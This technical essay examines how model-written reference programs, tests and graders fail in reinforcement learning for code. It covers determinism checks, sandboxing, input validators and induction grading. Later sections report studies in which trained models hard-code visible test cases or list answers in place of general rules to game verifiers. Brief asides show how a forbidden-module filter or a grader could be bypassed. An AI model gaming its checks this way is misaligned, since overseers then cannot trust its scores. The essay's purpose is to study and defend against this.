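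A faulty reference program is systematic in this sense, but it is harder to exploit than a keyword because it rewards only particular wrong values on particular inputs. Zhu and Kang tested a closer case by replacing correct answers to maths problems with wrong answers from a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A standard correction for noisy rewards failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answers helped.

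When Zhu and Kang used random answers instead, training failed completely, whereas models trained on the model-written wrong answers still improved, though by less. This evidence therefore doesn't show that consistent errors always do more damage. Consistent errors are arguably harder to notice, however, because scores can rise even when some of the answers are wrong.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers unit tests directly. In some of its experiments, Gupta and Joshi flipped test results for a whole group of attempts at once, swapping passes and failures. They report that group-level flips of up to 15% kept the best validation score within 2 points of the run without errors. But a flipped test passes every wrong program, whereas a test with a wrong expected output fails nearly every program, right or wrong. The experiments also don't model blind spots that persist through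 training, which a proposer with a recurring misunderstanding would produce.

The effect of a wrong expected output also depends on the training algorithm. Many methods compare each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. If the error makes every attempt fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. *Absolute Zero* compares answers across all tasks of the same type, so a correct program that fails counts as worse than average, and training makes it less likely.

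### Execution doesn't choose the inputs

A test suite can miss most bugs even if all its expected outputs are correct. To measure this, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues made an average of 74 mutants per application, each a copy that breaks one requirement, and counted how many the valid tests caught.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
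| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the application to run | 98.4% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol are the most relevant comparison. When Sol could run the real application, most of its invalid tests disappeared, but the share of mutants caught rose by only 0.4 points. Its suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites and often left out combinations of inputs. For example, one application has a search command that must accept several files, and one mutant ignores the second. Sol tested the command with a single file, so its test could not detect the mutant, no matter how accurate the expected output was.

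Execution should help most on harder inputs, because the interpreter computes them as reliably as easy ones. But a model-written program is also more likely to be wrong on those inputs. If a proposer writes only lower-case sentences for the word-counting task, the suite will pass solvers regardless of how they handle capitals. Adding "The cat saw the dog" tests this, but the reference program counts "The" and "the" as different words and gives 5 as the expected output, so the better input replaces a gap in the tests with a wrong answer.

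## Which model-written programs and inputs are fit to serve as references?

Before a system stores a program's outputs as expected outputs, it usually checks that the program runs, uses nothing dangerous, finishes in time and gives the same output when run twice. The word-counting program passes all four checks because none of them compares a program with its intended task. The checks are meant to exclude programs without a single, stable output.

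### The checks in *Absolute Zero*

Zhao and colleagues list three checks for a proposed program and input:

1. Python runs the program on the input. The pair passes if the program raises no error and returns something.
2. The system rejects programs that use certain modules (libraries of ready-made code).
3. The system runs the program on the same input again and rejects it if the outputs differ.

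The proposer's prompt also requires the program to finish within ten seconds on a modern processor. This limit isn't among the listed checks, but a system that runs model-written code needs to enforce a time limit, or one endless loop will stall it.

The first check excludes programs whose correct behaviour is to raise an error, such as a function that refuses a negative age.

The checks cover one program on one input, so a program that passes them may still fail on other inputs. Induction tasks give an accepted program ten new inputs. The paper's text applies the full procedure to each new input, but its pseudocode applies only the first check. Under the pseudocode, a program whose output is stable for short lists but random for long ones could enter the induction buffer.

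### Forbidden words and isolation

Zhao and colleagues present the published list of 15 entries as protection against code that might harm the Python environment, but many of the entries make more sense as a way to exclude unstable or impractical tasks. The reasons in this table are therefore inferences.

| Forbidden names | Probable reason | Harmless tasks also excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random | Output changes between runs | Simulations with a fixed seed |
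| time, datetime, calendar | Output depends on the clock | Counting the days between two dates |
| hashlib, bcrypt | Abduction would require reversing a hash | Computing a checksum |
| threading, multiprocessing, pebble, subprocess | Timing affects the result, or the code starts other programs | Splitting a sum between workers |
| os.sys, os.path, os.environ, sys.exit | The code can inspect or stop its surroundings | Joining parts of a file path |
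| logging | The code writes messages | Programs that log their steps but return a normal value |

The prompt forbids these words "in any form, even in comments". A filter that applied this rule literally would reject a program for the comment "process one item at a time" or for a variable called `runtime`.

The printed list also omits `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, even though the paper's text gives it as an example of a restricted package. Also missing are `socket`, which opens network connections, and Python's built-in `open`, which reads and writes files. A program can get past a text filter by assembling a forbidden name while it runs, as in `__import__("ran" + "dom")`.

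Isolation limits what a program can do, regardless of how it was written. A typical set-up runs each program in a container with its own file system and hides the rest of the machine. The operator turns off the network, caps memory, processor time and the number of processes, and deletes the container afterwards. Containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates the program more strongly. Zhao and colleagues used parts of an existing Python executor, and they recommend remote services such as E2B for safer execution.

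A program isolated in a container can still read the clock and draw random numbers, so its outputs may change between runs. Isolation can replace the word filter as a safety measure, which would let path-handling programs back into training, but the system would still need to test whether outputs change.

### Why a time limit?

Ideally, a system would reject programs that run forever and accept all the others. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Suppose someone wrote a function `halts(p, i)` that always correctly determined whether program p finishes on input i. They could then write:

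```python
def g(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return "done"
```

When `g` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true and finishes if `halts` returns false. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no such function can exist. A checker can still recognise many programs that finish, such as those without loops or recursion.

With a time limit, the system can run a program and check whether it finishes in time, instead of having to determine whether it ever finishes. The limit excludes some programs that would eventually finish, such as exhaustive searches and long simulations. It also makes admission depend on the machine. A ten-second limit admits a program that takes 8 seconds on one computer but rejects it on a computer two-thirds as fast, where it takes 12. A program can also exceed the limit because the machine is busy. Counting executed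 instructions instead of seconds would make the decisions more reproducible.

The time limit can also matter during grading. In an abduction task, the solver chooses the input, and the program may take far longer on that input than on the proposer's. Suppose a program counts up to n one step at a time and returns the remainder after dividing n by 7. The proposer's input is 10 and the output is 3. An answer of 7,000,000,000,003 is also correct, but the program won't count that high in ten seconds.

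### What do two matching runs establish?

Zhao and colleagues define a deterministic program as one that gives the same output on every independent run, for every possible input. They approximate this by running the program twice on one input, to save computation.

Suppose a program returns its usual value with probability 0.95 and a second value with probability 0.05. Two independent runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and ten runs all agree with probability of about 0.6.

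| Probability of the second value | Passes two runs | Passes ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 68% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

It would take 59 runs to reduce the pass rate of the 5% program below 5%.

The check protects the stored output better than these figures suggest. If the 5% program passes two runs, the chance that both returned the rare value is 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.3%, compared with 5% for a single run. If an induction task stores ten outputs without repeat runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one is the rare value.

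An unstable program can still cause grading errors after a correct value has been stored. In abduction, the grader runs the program again on the solver's input, so a right answer to the 5% task fails one time in twenty. These failures make the task look hard, so a proposer rewarded for hard tasks has an incentive to write tests with random verdicts. Systems that plant bugs in existing repositories face a similar problem and need tests that fail consistently.

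### Output that changes only between processes

The calculation above assumes that the runs are independent. The published check makes both calls in the same Python process. Slightly simplified, it is:

```python
returns = f(inputs)
if returns != f(inputs):
    raise Exception("Non-deterministic code")
repr(returns)
```

The hash seed is the most important of the things that stay fixed within a process but change in the next one. Python converts each string to a number called a hash, which helps determine where the string goes in a set. According to Python's *Command line and environment*, Python mixes the seed, an unpredictable random value, into these hashes, so they differ between runs. This protects web servers against attackers who send many strings chosen to slow down lookups.

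This program uses no forbidden module:

```python
def f(text):
    return list(set(text.split()))[0]
```

The program splits the text into words, puts them in a set to remove repeats, and returns the first word in the set's order. For "red green blue", both calls in one process might return "green", so the program passes. In a later process, the same call might return "blue". More calls in the same process wouldn't help, because they would all use the same seed.

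This has caused trouble in ordinary software. *PYTHONHASHSEED and Testing* (2018) describes an intermittent test failure involving the order of dictionaries in Python 2.7. The author reran the tests with the seeds from a passing run and a failing run, and each seed gave a consistent result. Dictionaries now keep their entries in the order they were added, but sets do not.

Seeding Python's random-number generator doesn't make the order of a set of strings repeatable either. In *Random.seed does not affect string hash randomization leading to non-intuitive results*, a report on Python's bug tracker, a user fixes the seed, draws one item from a set of 500 strings, and gets a different item on each run.

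An operator can fix the hash seed for every process with `PYTHONHASHSEED`. In *Disable python hash randomization*, developers at the physics laboratory CERN proposed switching off the randomisation to make their test runs reproducible. They said code ideally wouldn't depend on hashes at all, but that this is hard to achieve. Even with a fixed seed, a set's order may change after an upgrade. Steven D'Aprano warned, according to the Linux and free software news site LWN, that the order also depends on the sequence of operations and on the current implementation, which can change without notice.

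For training tasks, a fixed seed would make the expected output reproducible, but the task would still be unreasonable because a solver reading the program above has no practical way to work out which word comes first. It would be better to run each program in several new processes with different seeds and reject it if the outputs differ. If two words are equally likely to come first, two processes will agree half the time, so the system needs to run more than two.

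Programs that return the set itself are fine, because Python treats two sets with the same members as equal whatever their order.

### State left over from the first call

A program can also change its own surroundings when it runs. If a function adds its argument to a global list and returns the list's length, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. The check correctly rejects it. But suppose the function returns the list:

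```python
history = []

def f(x):
    history.append(x)
    return history
```

Python's *Data model* distinguishes an object's identity from its value. Here both calls return the same object. After the first call on the input 5, `returns` refers to the list [5]. The second call adds another 5 to that list and returns it, so the check compares [5, 5] with itself and finds no difference.

The last line of the check then converts `returns` to text. If the system stores that text, the expected output is [5, 5], although a single call in a new process returns [5]. A solver that correctly predicts [5] fails the deduction task. The abduction task becomes impossible, because no input makes a single call return two items. Copying the first output before the second call, or running each call in a new process, would expose the difference.

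The proposer's prompt forbids external state, but the system accepts programs with global variables. Zhao and colleagues removed global variables from the seed programs. They also tried removing them throughout training because some gave away the answer. Performance dropped noticeably, so they left them in.

The published check builds a new input for each call, which prevents it from rejecting stable programs just because they modify their input. For example, a function that removes and returns the last item of a list returns 3 on [1, 2, 3]. If the checker reused that list for a second call, the function would return 2, and the checker would wrongly reject it.

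### Outputs that don't survive storage

The check stores the output as text using Python's `repr`, and the grader later inserts that text into new code and compares values with `==`. This works for whole numbers, strings, and lists or dictionaries of them, but not for every value a program can return.

| Returned value | Passes the repeat check? | Stored text | Can Python read it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
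| 0.1 + 0.2 | Yes | `0.30000000000000004` | Yes |
| Infinity | Yes | `inf` | Only if the program defines the name `inf` |
| NaN | No | None | Not applicable |
| A list containing `math.nan` | Yes | `[nan]` | Only if the program defines the name `nan` |
| A new custom object with no equality rule | No | None | Not applicable |
| A custom object with an equality rule but no text form | Yes | A class name and memory address | No |

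NaN ("not a number") is the result of undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. The standard for computer arithmetic makes NaN unequal to everything, including itself. The repeat check therefore treats a program that returns NaN as non-deterministic and rejects it, even if it returns NaN every time. A list containing `math.nan` can pass because Python first checks whether the two items are the same object, and both calls use the same `math.nan` object.

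The proposer's prompt explicitly allows custom classes. Unless a class defines equality, Python treats its instances as equal only if they are the same object, so a program that builds a new instance on each call fails the check.

If a value passes the check but Python can't read it back, every attempt at the task can fail, yet the task stays in the buffer. A system could prevent this by reading the stored text back when it admits the task and checking that the result equals the original value.

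JSON, a common text format for test data, turns Python tuples into lists and numeric dictionary keys into strings, so a program's real output may no longer match the stored one.

Decimals usually stay the same when stored, but two correct programs can still compute slightly different values. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A reference program that adds from left to right passes every check, but a solver's correct program that adds from right to left fails the test. Mathematical libraries can also differ in the last digits from one machine to another. Accepting small relative differences, such as one part in a billion, prevents most of these false failures. The tolerance has to stay small because, in Egashira, Vero and colleagues' experiment, training suffered when the grader accepted answers that were only close.

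In Python, `True`, `1` and `1.0` are all equal, but the list `[1, 2]` doesn't equal the tuple `(1, 2)`. A solver that returns a tuple will therefore fail against an expected list, even if the problem statement specifies only "the two numbers".

### Inputs that break the problem's own rules

A program may return a value for an input that the problem doesn't allow. Suppose the statement asks for the position of a target number in a sorted list, and the reference program is:

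```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def f(numbers, target):
    return bisect_left(numbers, target)
```

The reference program uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list it is searching and relies on the list being sorted. On the unsorted list [5, 1, 3] with target 1, it returns 0, although 1 is at position 1. A solver that checks the items one by one returns 1 and fails the test. Both programs are correct on every input that the statement allows, and the reference program passes all the checks above.

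This input would be valid in a deduction task, but a problem with a written statement also needs a validator, which checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits.

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used validators to audit several datasets' test inputs for programming-contest problems, sampling 2,000 problems.

| Dataset | Inputs within the problem's limits |
| --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 71.4% |
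| TACO | 81.8% |
| HardTests | 97.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% |

More than a quarter of the inputs in CodeContests were invalid. Shi and colleagues note that its creators generated inputs by altering existing ones, which can easily break a rule such as "the list is sorted". A language model wrote the inputs for TACO, and models don't reliably follow complicated rules either.

The audit depends on the validators, which a model also wrote. To improve them, the model tried to get each validator to accept an invalid input or reject an unusual valid one. The validator was rewritten after each success, and the process stopped after a set number of consecutive failed attempts. People reviewed all the modified validators, and repaired or wrote the code themselves in fewer than 5% of cases. Those were mostly hard problems whose inputs are difficult to check, for instance when the statement promises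 that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once.

Existing validators rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. For one problem in CodeContests+, the validator rejected memory blocks of size 1, which the statement allows, so no test could cover the smallest case. For another, the statement allows at most 100,000 friendships among up to 2,000 people, but the validator accepted up to about two million, one for every possible pair. A correct program designed for the stated limit could run out of time on an input that large.

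Invalid inputs can also make a test suite look stronger than it is, because a wrong program may fail only on inputs it never had to handle. On 1,000 problems from CodeContests+ with more than one acceptable output, removing the invalid inputs lowered the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected from 82.18% to 82.08% and raised the share of correct programs they accepted from 95.34% to 95.50%. These changes are tiny, but that dataset had very few invalid inputs. The effect could be larger in CodeContests.

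Shi and colleagues then used a model to search for valid inputs that would make particular wrong programs fail. The model wrote only the inputs, and a verified solution supplied the expected outputs. After they had also improved the code that judges outputs, adding these inputs raised the share of wrong programs rejected on the same 1,000 problems from 84.0% to 96.1%. The share of correct programs accepted fell only slightly, from 96.6% to 96.4%.

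They also trained Qwen3-4B separately with the original and the strengthened tests, and compared the results on 287 problems from another contest site. The published percentages work out to 122 problems solved on the first attempt before training, 126 after training with the original tests, and 134 after training with the strengthened ones. The eight-problem difference between the two sets of tests is small, and most of it probably comes from the harder inputs, since nearly all the original inputs were already valid.

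This method is harder to apply to tasks that a model invents. A contest problem comes with input limits that a validator can enforce. In *Absolute Zero*, the message in an induction task need not include any limits, so a validator may have nothing to enforce. If the proposer also supplied the limits, it could leave out the same case in the statement, the program and the validator.

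## How should an answer be graded when many inputs or programs fit?

A deduction task has one right answer, the program's output. In an abduction task, several inputs may produce the given output, and in an induction task, infinitely many programs fit the input-output pairs the solver sees. A grader that compared the solver's answer with the stored input or program would reject correct answers, so graders run code instead. But running code can give credit for lucky guesses and for programs that only list the known cases.

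### Running the program on the solver's input

Zhao and colleagues grade an abduction task by running the program on the solver's input and comparing the result with the stored output. In one example they print, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, looks for a running total that exceeds an earlier one by the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input that makes the program return 1. After several failed attempts, it answered with the list [2, −1, 1] and the target 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second total, which is 1. The grader accepted this answer even though the stored input was different.

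Infinitely many other answers would also have been right. Any list [1, t] with target t has the running totals 1 and 1 + t, so the program returns 1. A grader that compared inputs would have accepted only one correct answer.

In another example, the proposer's code is meant to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list, but it only counts the items and fills a grid with numbers that depend on the count. Working backwards from the printed output shows that any list of exactly 20 items produces it. A grader that compared inputs would require the solver to guess 20 values that have no effect. The task still isn't trivial, because the output has 16 numbers and a solver that guessed a 16-item list would fail.

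The grader should also treat the solver's answer as data. The published template pastes the answer between the brackets of a function call. If nothing else checks the text, the answer `1) or (True` passes for any program that runs on the input 1. A parser that accepts only plain values, such as Python's `ast.literal_eval`, would prevent this.

Programs with random output, which the training system forbids, need a different kind of grader. In a demonstration task that Zhao and colleagues wrote by hand, the program blanks out 51 random cells of a completed Sudoku board, and the solver has to recover the board. If a grader ran the program again on the correct board, the chance of blanking the same cells would be about 1 in 10²², so the grader would have to check the solver's board against the Sudoku rules and the visible cells instead.

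### When is a guess enough?

Accepting every matching input makes guessing easier. If a program performs a long calculation and returns only whether the result is odd, a solver that can't follow the calculation may still earn the reward about half the time. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. The problem is less serious for a simple program, such as one that returns only whether a string's length is odd, because a solver hardly needs to guess.

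A program with a yes-or-no output can still be hard to satisfy by guessing. Another of the hand-written demonstrations turns an old puzzle about sums and products into a program that returns True for only one of 2,352 allowed pairs of numbers, 4 and 13. The trained model gave the right pair, but didn't derive it in its printed reasoning. It may have remembered the answer, which the grader can't detect.

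A system could estimate how easy a task is to guess by running the program on many varied inputs and measuring how often it returns the stored output. It could then drop tasks where that share is high. It could also ask for several inputs at once. For example, if the solver had to supply three strings with specified odd or even lengths, random guesses would pass one time in eight.

### A table that fits every visible pair

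An induction grader runs the solver's program on a finite set of inputs. Comparing the text of two programs wouldn't work, because programs that look different may do the same thing, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input.

If the solver saw all of those inputs, it could pass without finding the rule. In the earlier example, the reference program replaces each number in a list with another number and adds up the results. This program fits all five visible pairs:

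```python
def f(numbers):
    seen = {(0,): 2, (1, 2, 3): 4, (4, 1): 7, (2, 1, 0): 6, (3, 0, 2, 4): 7}
    return seen.get(tuple(numbers), 7)
```

One program looks up its input list in a table of the five visible pairs and returns 7, the most common visible output, if the list isn't there. The expected outputs of the five hidden pairs are 9, 7, 5, 10 and 10, so the program gets only one of them right. Zhao and colleagues require every pair to match, so the program fails. A reward equal to the fraction of all ten pairs matched would be 0.6.

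### How many hidden pairs are needed?

Hidden pairs work less well when one output is very common. Suppose one value occurs on 70% of inputs and a table uses it as the default. If the hidden inputs are independent random draws, the table passes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the value occurs on 90% of inputs, that rises to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Share of inputs with the common output | Passes 5 hidden pairs | Passes 10 | Passes 20 | Pairs needed to get below 5% |
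| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never | 5 |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

These are shares of tasks, not of attempts. The hidden pairs are the same for every attempt at a task, so a given table either always passes or always fails.

Chan and Cotterell (2026) state in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that a program that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs passes m random ones with probability (1 − e)^m, so the number of input-output pairs needed to catch it grows roughly in proportion to 1/e. This applies to any wrong program, including one that follows a real rule but mishandles a rare case.

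In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random. Five pairs can therefore do much better than in the table above if their inputs cover the rare outputs, or much worse if their inputs are similar.

### When a sensible rule fails

The grader can also reject a reasonable answer. Suppose the solver sees these pairs:

- [3, 1, 2] → 3
- [5, 4] → 5
- [7] → 7
- [9, 2, 6] → 9
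- [8, 8] → 8

The solver writes a program that returns the largest number, while the reference program returns the first. Both fit all five pairs, but on the hidden input [1, 4] the solver's program returns 4 and the expected output is 1. The solver fails even though nothing in the question favoured the reference program's rule. Adding more hidden pairs makes this error more likely, because each one is another chance for the two rules to differ.

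*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a program can fit ten input-output pairs and still differ from the reference program. The study took 1,114 Python functions from existing benchmarks and posed each one twice, with its real name and with a generic one, for a total of 2,228 cases. The first program written by OpenAI's o3-mini fitted all ten pairs in 1,506 cases (67.6%). Two testing tools then searched for inputs on which that program and the reference differed, and found none for 866 programs (38.9% of all cases). So about 42% of the programs that fitted all ten pairs differed from the reference on some other input.

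Some of these rules were probably just wrong, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of unfair rejections. But at least one rejection looks unfair. In a case that Wei and colleagues describe, the model had to work out that a function checks whether all the items in a collection are different. The model's program compares the items in pairs, while the reference program puts them in a set, which raises an error for some types of item. The model's program was rejected because it didn't raise the same error. *Absolute Zero* would have excluded that input, since it accepts only inputs on which the reference program runs successfully.

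Chan and Cotterell used the same functions and note that these may not be the programs people would find most plausible. They also found that when a language model gave one group of equivalent programs most of the probability, that group contained the reference program far less often than the probability implied. Agreement among a model's attempts is therefore weak evidence that the visible pairs determine the rule.

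### Do trained models list cases?

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether models list individual cases instead of writing a general rule when the grader allows it. They gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which a grader accepts if it checks only the given labels.

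To detect these answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and graded each answer again. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed afterwards, as a list of names would. A rule about red cars would still pass.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, and these results are for the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is what the score would have been if the grader had checked only labels.

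| Model | Found a real rule | Used a shortcut | Score from labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Checking only the labels would have reversed the order of the three GPT-5 models and put the weakest one first.

Shortcuts were rare on easy tasks and became more common with more reasoning. GPT-5 Mini used none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Some were disguised as rules, for example by defining an eastbound train as one with any car from a list of named cars. A filter that checks only for bare lists would miss these.

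Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the models without such training never used one. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that had this training also used no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, used 13 shortcuts.

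Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of the same 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. With the grader that checked the original labels, the model's rewards before and after renaming began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10 by the end. With the grader that renamed the objects, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on a single kind of task, so it shows that checking the original labels can teach a model shortcuts, but not how often it will.

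The label-checking grader had no hidden examples, so a list of cases was enough to pass. *X-Coder* (2026), which used hidden tests, reports a manual inspection of 700 answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Of the 700 answers, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four gave a constant or a similarly empty guess. All but one of these 60 failed every hidden test. The exception also contained a correct general algorithm, so it didn't need its list.

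The hidden tests kept lists from inflating the score, but they didn't stop the model from writing them. Lists and guesses made up 59 of the 134 failed answers (44%). The model may have fallen back on the samples when it couldn't solve a problem, which would match the train experiment, where shortcuts were concentrated on hard tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) prints two such programs from models trained by reinforcement learning. One was supposed to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the program always returned 1. That is correct for every prime number, but a single test with an even number above 2 would have shown the program was wrong.

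The other program, for a function called `sum_squares`, returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else. Plain addition also fits both visible tests. The benchmark's actual rule squares the items at some positions and cubes those at others, so a solver that inferred addition from the tests would have failed too.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training mathematically and finds that a model's average reward can rise while its performance on the intended task falls, as the model produces more wrong answers that the grader accepts. The reward curve alone therefore can't show whether a model is learning rules or lists.

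### Choosing better inputs

The easiest improvement is to choose hidden inputs by their outputs, which takes only a few more runs of the reference program. If at least one hidden pair has an output other than the most common one, a lookup table that defaults to the most common output will fail unless it lists that pair's input.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends slightly changing any visible input that a program treats as a special case. Changing [4, 1] to [4, 2] in the number-replacement task changes the expected output from 7 to 5, but the table above still returns 7. *TestJack* also recommends searching the program for values copied from the tests. A person has to review the matches because values such as 0 appear in many legitimate programs.

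Hidden inputs should differ in size as well. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes small machines for binary arithmetic that give the right answer on every input of up to three or five digits but stop too early on longer ones. Adding more short inputs would not reveal this fault.

Zhao and colleagues' prompt already tells the proposer to write inputs that cover the whole input space and produce diverse outputs, but the system doesn't check whether it does. They also tried rewarding the proposer for programs unlike earlier ones and for unusual inputs or outputs, and saw no significant difference in performance. That result doesn't show whether fewer lists would have passed, and they did not report this separately.

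The proposer may not reliably supply variety. Chae and colleagues found that the model's output became less random during *Absolute Zero* training, although the proposer's output stayed more random than the solver's. They didn't measure the variety of the inputs directly. A fixed rule, such as allowing no output to appear in more than two of the five hidden pairs, would not depend on the proposer. But it would exclude yes-or-no functions, because one of their two outputs must appear at least three times.

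The system could also drop any task whose answer can be read directly from the visible pairs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports dropping training problems whose only public test already appears in the question, to prevent this kind of hacking.

None of these measures helps a solver that wrote a sensible but different rule. The system can help that solver only by changing the visible pairs. If it had shown [1, 4] → 1, the solver could have inferred that the reference program returns the first number, not the largest. Chan and Cotterell find such inputs systematically. They have a language model write many candidate programs, group the programs that agree on a sample of inputs, and pick the input whose output is expected to narrow down the groups most.

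In the experiments, the model asked for the outputs of inputs chosen in this way. Each output was guaranteed to provide between 0.70 and 0.99 bits of information on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for inputs chosen at random or for diversity. (One bit halves the remaining possibilities.) The method needed fewer rounds than the other ways of choosing inputs, but its final accuracy was about the same. It usually did better than letting the model choose its own inputs. Starting from ten pairs, Qwen2.5-32B found 41.5% of the functions with the method and 29.9% when choosing for itself, while Ministral-8B found 22.6% with the method and 26.4% when choosing for itself.

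A training system could do this before showing the task to the solver, because it already has the reference program, but it would need to run several candidate programs for every task. More pairs help even without this selection. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 pairs to 30, o3-mini's success rate rose from 51.3% to 56.1%.

### Limiting the length of the program

Because a table gets longer with every pair it lists and a general rule doesn't, a grader could limit the length of the solver's program or prefer shorter ones. Not counting the first line and the indentation, the table above is 106 characters long, and the original reference program is 91 with its dictionary on one line.

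Chan and Cotterell use a theorem that explains why simpler programs deserve more trust. Suppose a language model gave a program the probability p before the test, and the program then agrees with the reference on N random inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is no higher than:

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

Long tables tend to have a very small p. With δ = 0.05 and N = 256, the error rate is at most 6.6% if p is 2⁻²⁰ and at most 28% if p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With N = 5, both limits are above 100%, so the theorem can't justify grading on five pairs.

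Length limits are hard to set. The faulty machines in *Differentiable Exact Learning* need 14 and 38 internal states, while the correct ones need 11 and 32. A limit would have to fall in the narrow gap between each pair, and nobody knows the length of the shortest correct program in advance. The length of the reference program is known, but a solver may have a good reason to write a longer one, such as making the code clearer.

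A preference for short programs can favour the wrong answer. When every visible output is 1, the shortest program that fits is `return 1`. A length limit helps exclude long lookup tables, but excluding programs that return a constant requires more varied outputs.

### Using a message to narrow the choice

A message can rule out programs that fit all the pairs. For example, "Return the first number in the list" rules out a program that returns the largest number, without any additional pairs. Showing the function's real name also helped in Wei and colleagues' experiments, raising o3-mini's success rate from 52.7% to 59.5% and Llama-3.1-405B's from 26.7% to 38.6%. Some of this gain may come from memorization, since the functions belong to public benchmarks and a name can lead a model to reproduce a solution from its training data.

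The more precise the message, the less the solver has to infer. If the message describes the program completely, the task becomes ordinary programming from a description, and the input-output pairs serve only as tests. Zhao and colleagues try to find a middle ground by prompting for inputs and a message that together make the task challenging but not impossible. The message must also be true of the reference program, or it will steer the solver away from a rule it could have found from the pairs alone.

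## What happens when the written problem and the reference program disagree?

A misleading description can't make the expected output of a deduction task wrong, because the task is only to work out what the program returns. Zhao and colleagues print a task whose program starts with a line describing it as a check for whether a string contains given substrings. The program actually returns True only if the string begins with "code". For the printed input, "cookie", the description and the program both give False. For "barcode", the description suggests True but the program returns False, and False would still be the right answer.

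In induction tasks, the solver sees a message instead of the program. A vague message, like the one in the number-replacement task, contains almost nothing that could be wrong, but a message that describes the rule can mislead. In the sorting task described earlier, the solver has to multiply the element at index i by n − i, but the message doesn't specify whether positions start at 0 or 1. If they start at 1, the list [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×0 = 10, which is the total the solver first reached. The visible output, 20, shows that positions start at 0.

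Many programming tasks come with a statement and few or no examples, so the solver may have no way to settle such a question.

### One statement, two answers

Suppose the statement is "Return the second-largest number in the list" and the input is [5, 5, 3]. Two short programs give different answers:

```python
def by_position(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

def by_value(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
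```

`by_position` sorts the list into [3, 5, 5] and returns the next-to-last number, 5. `by_value` removes the repeated 5 first and returns 3. The programs differ only when the largest number occurs more than once. Both readings are sensible. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, two bids of 5 make the price 5. A customer looking for the next price below a shop's most expensive item wants 3.

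In the following table, the reference program is always `by_position`, so the expected output is always 5.

| What is wrong | Intended answer | Statement | Who fails unfairly | Who passes undeservedly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the program | 3 | "Return the second-largest distinct number" | A solver that returns 3 | A solver that overlooks "distinct" |
| Only the statement | 5 | "Return the second-largest distinct number" | A solver that follows the statement and returns 3 | A solver that overlooks "distinct" |
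| The statement is ambiguous | 5 | "Return the second-largest number" | A solver that removes repeats | Nobody, though some solvers pass by luck |
| The statement and program share an error | 3 | "Sort the list and return the next-to-last number" | Nobody who follows the statement | A solver that follows the statement, if the goal was the intended task |

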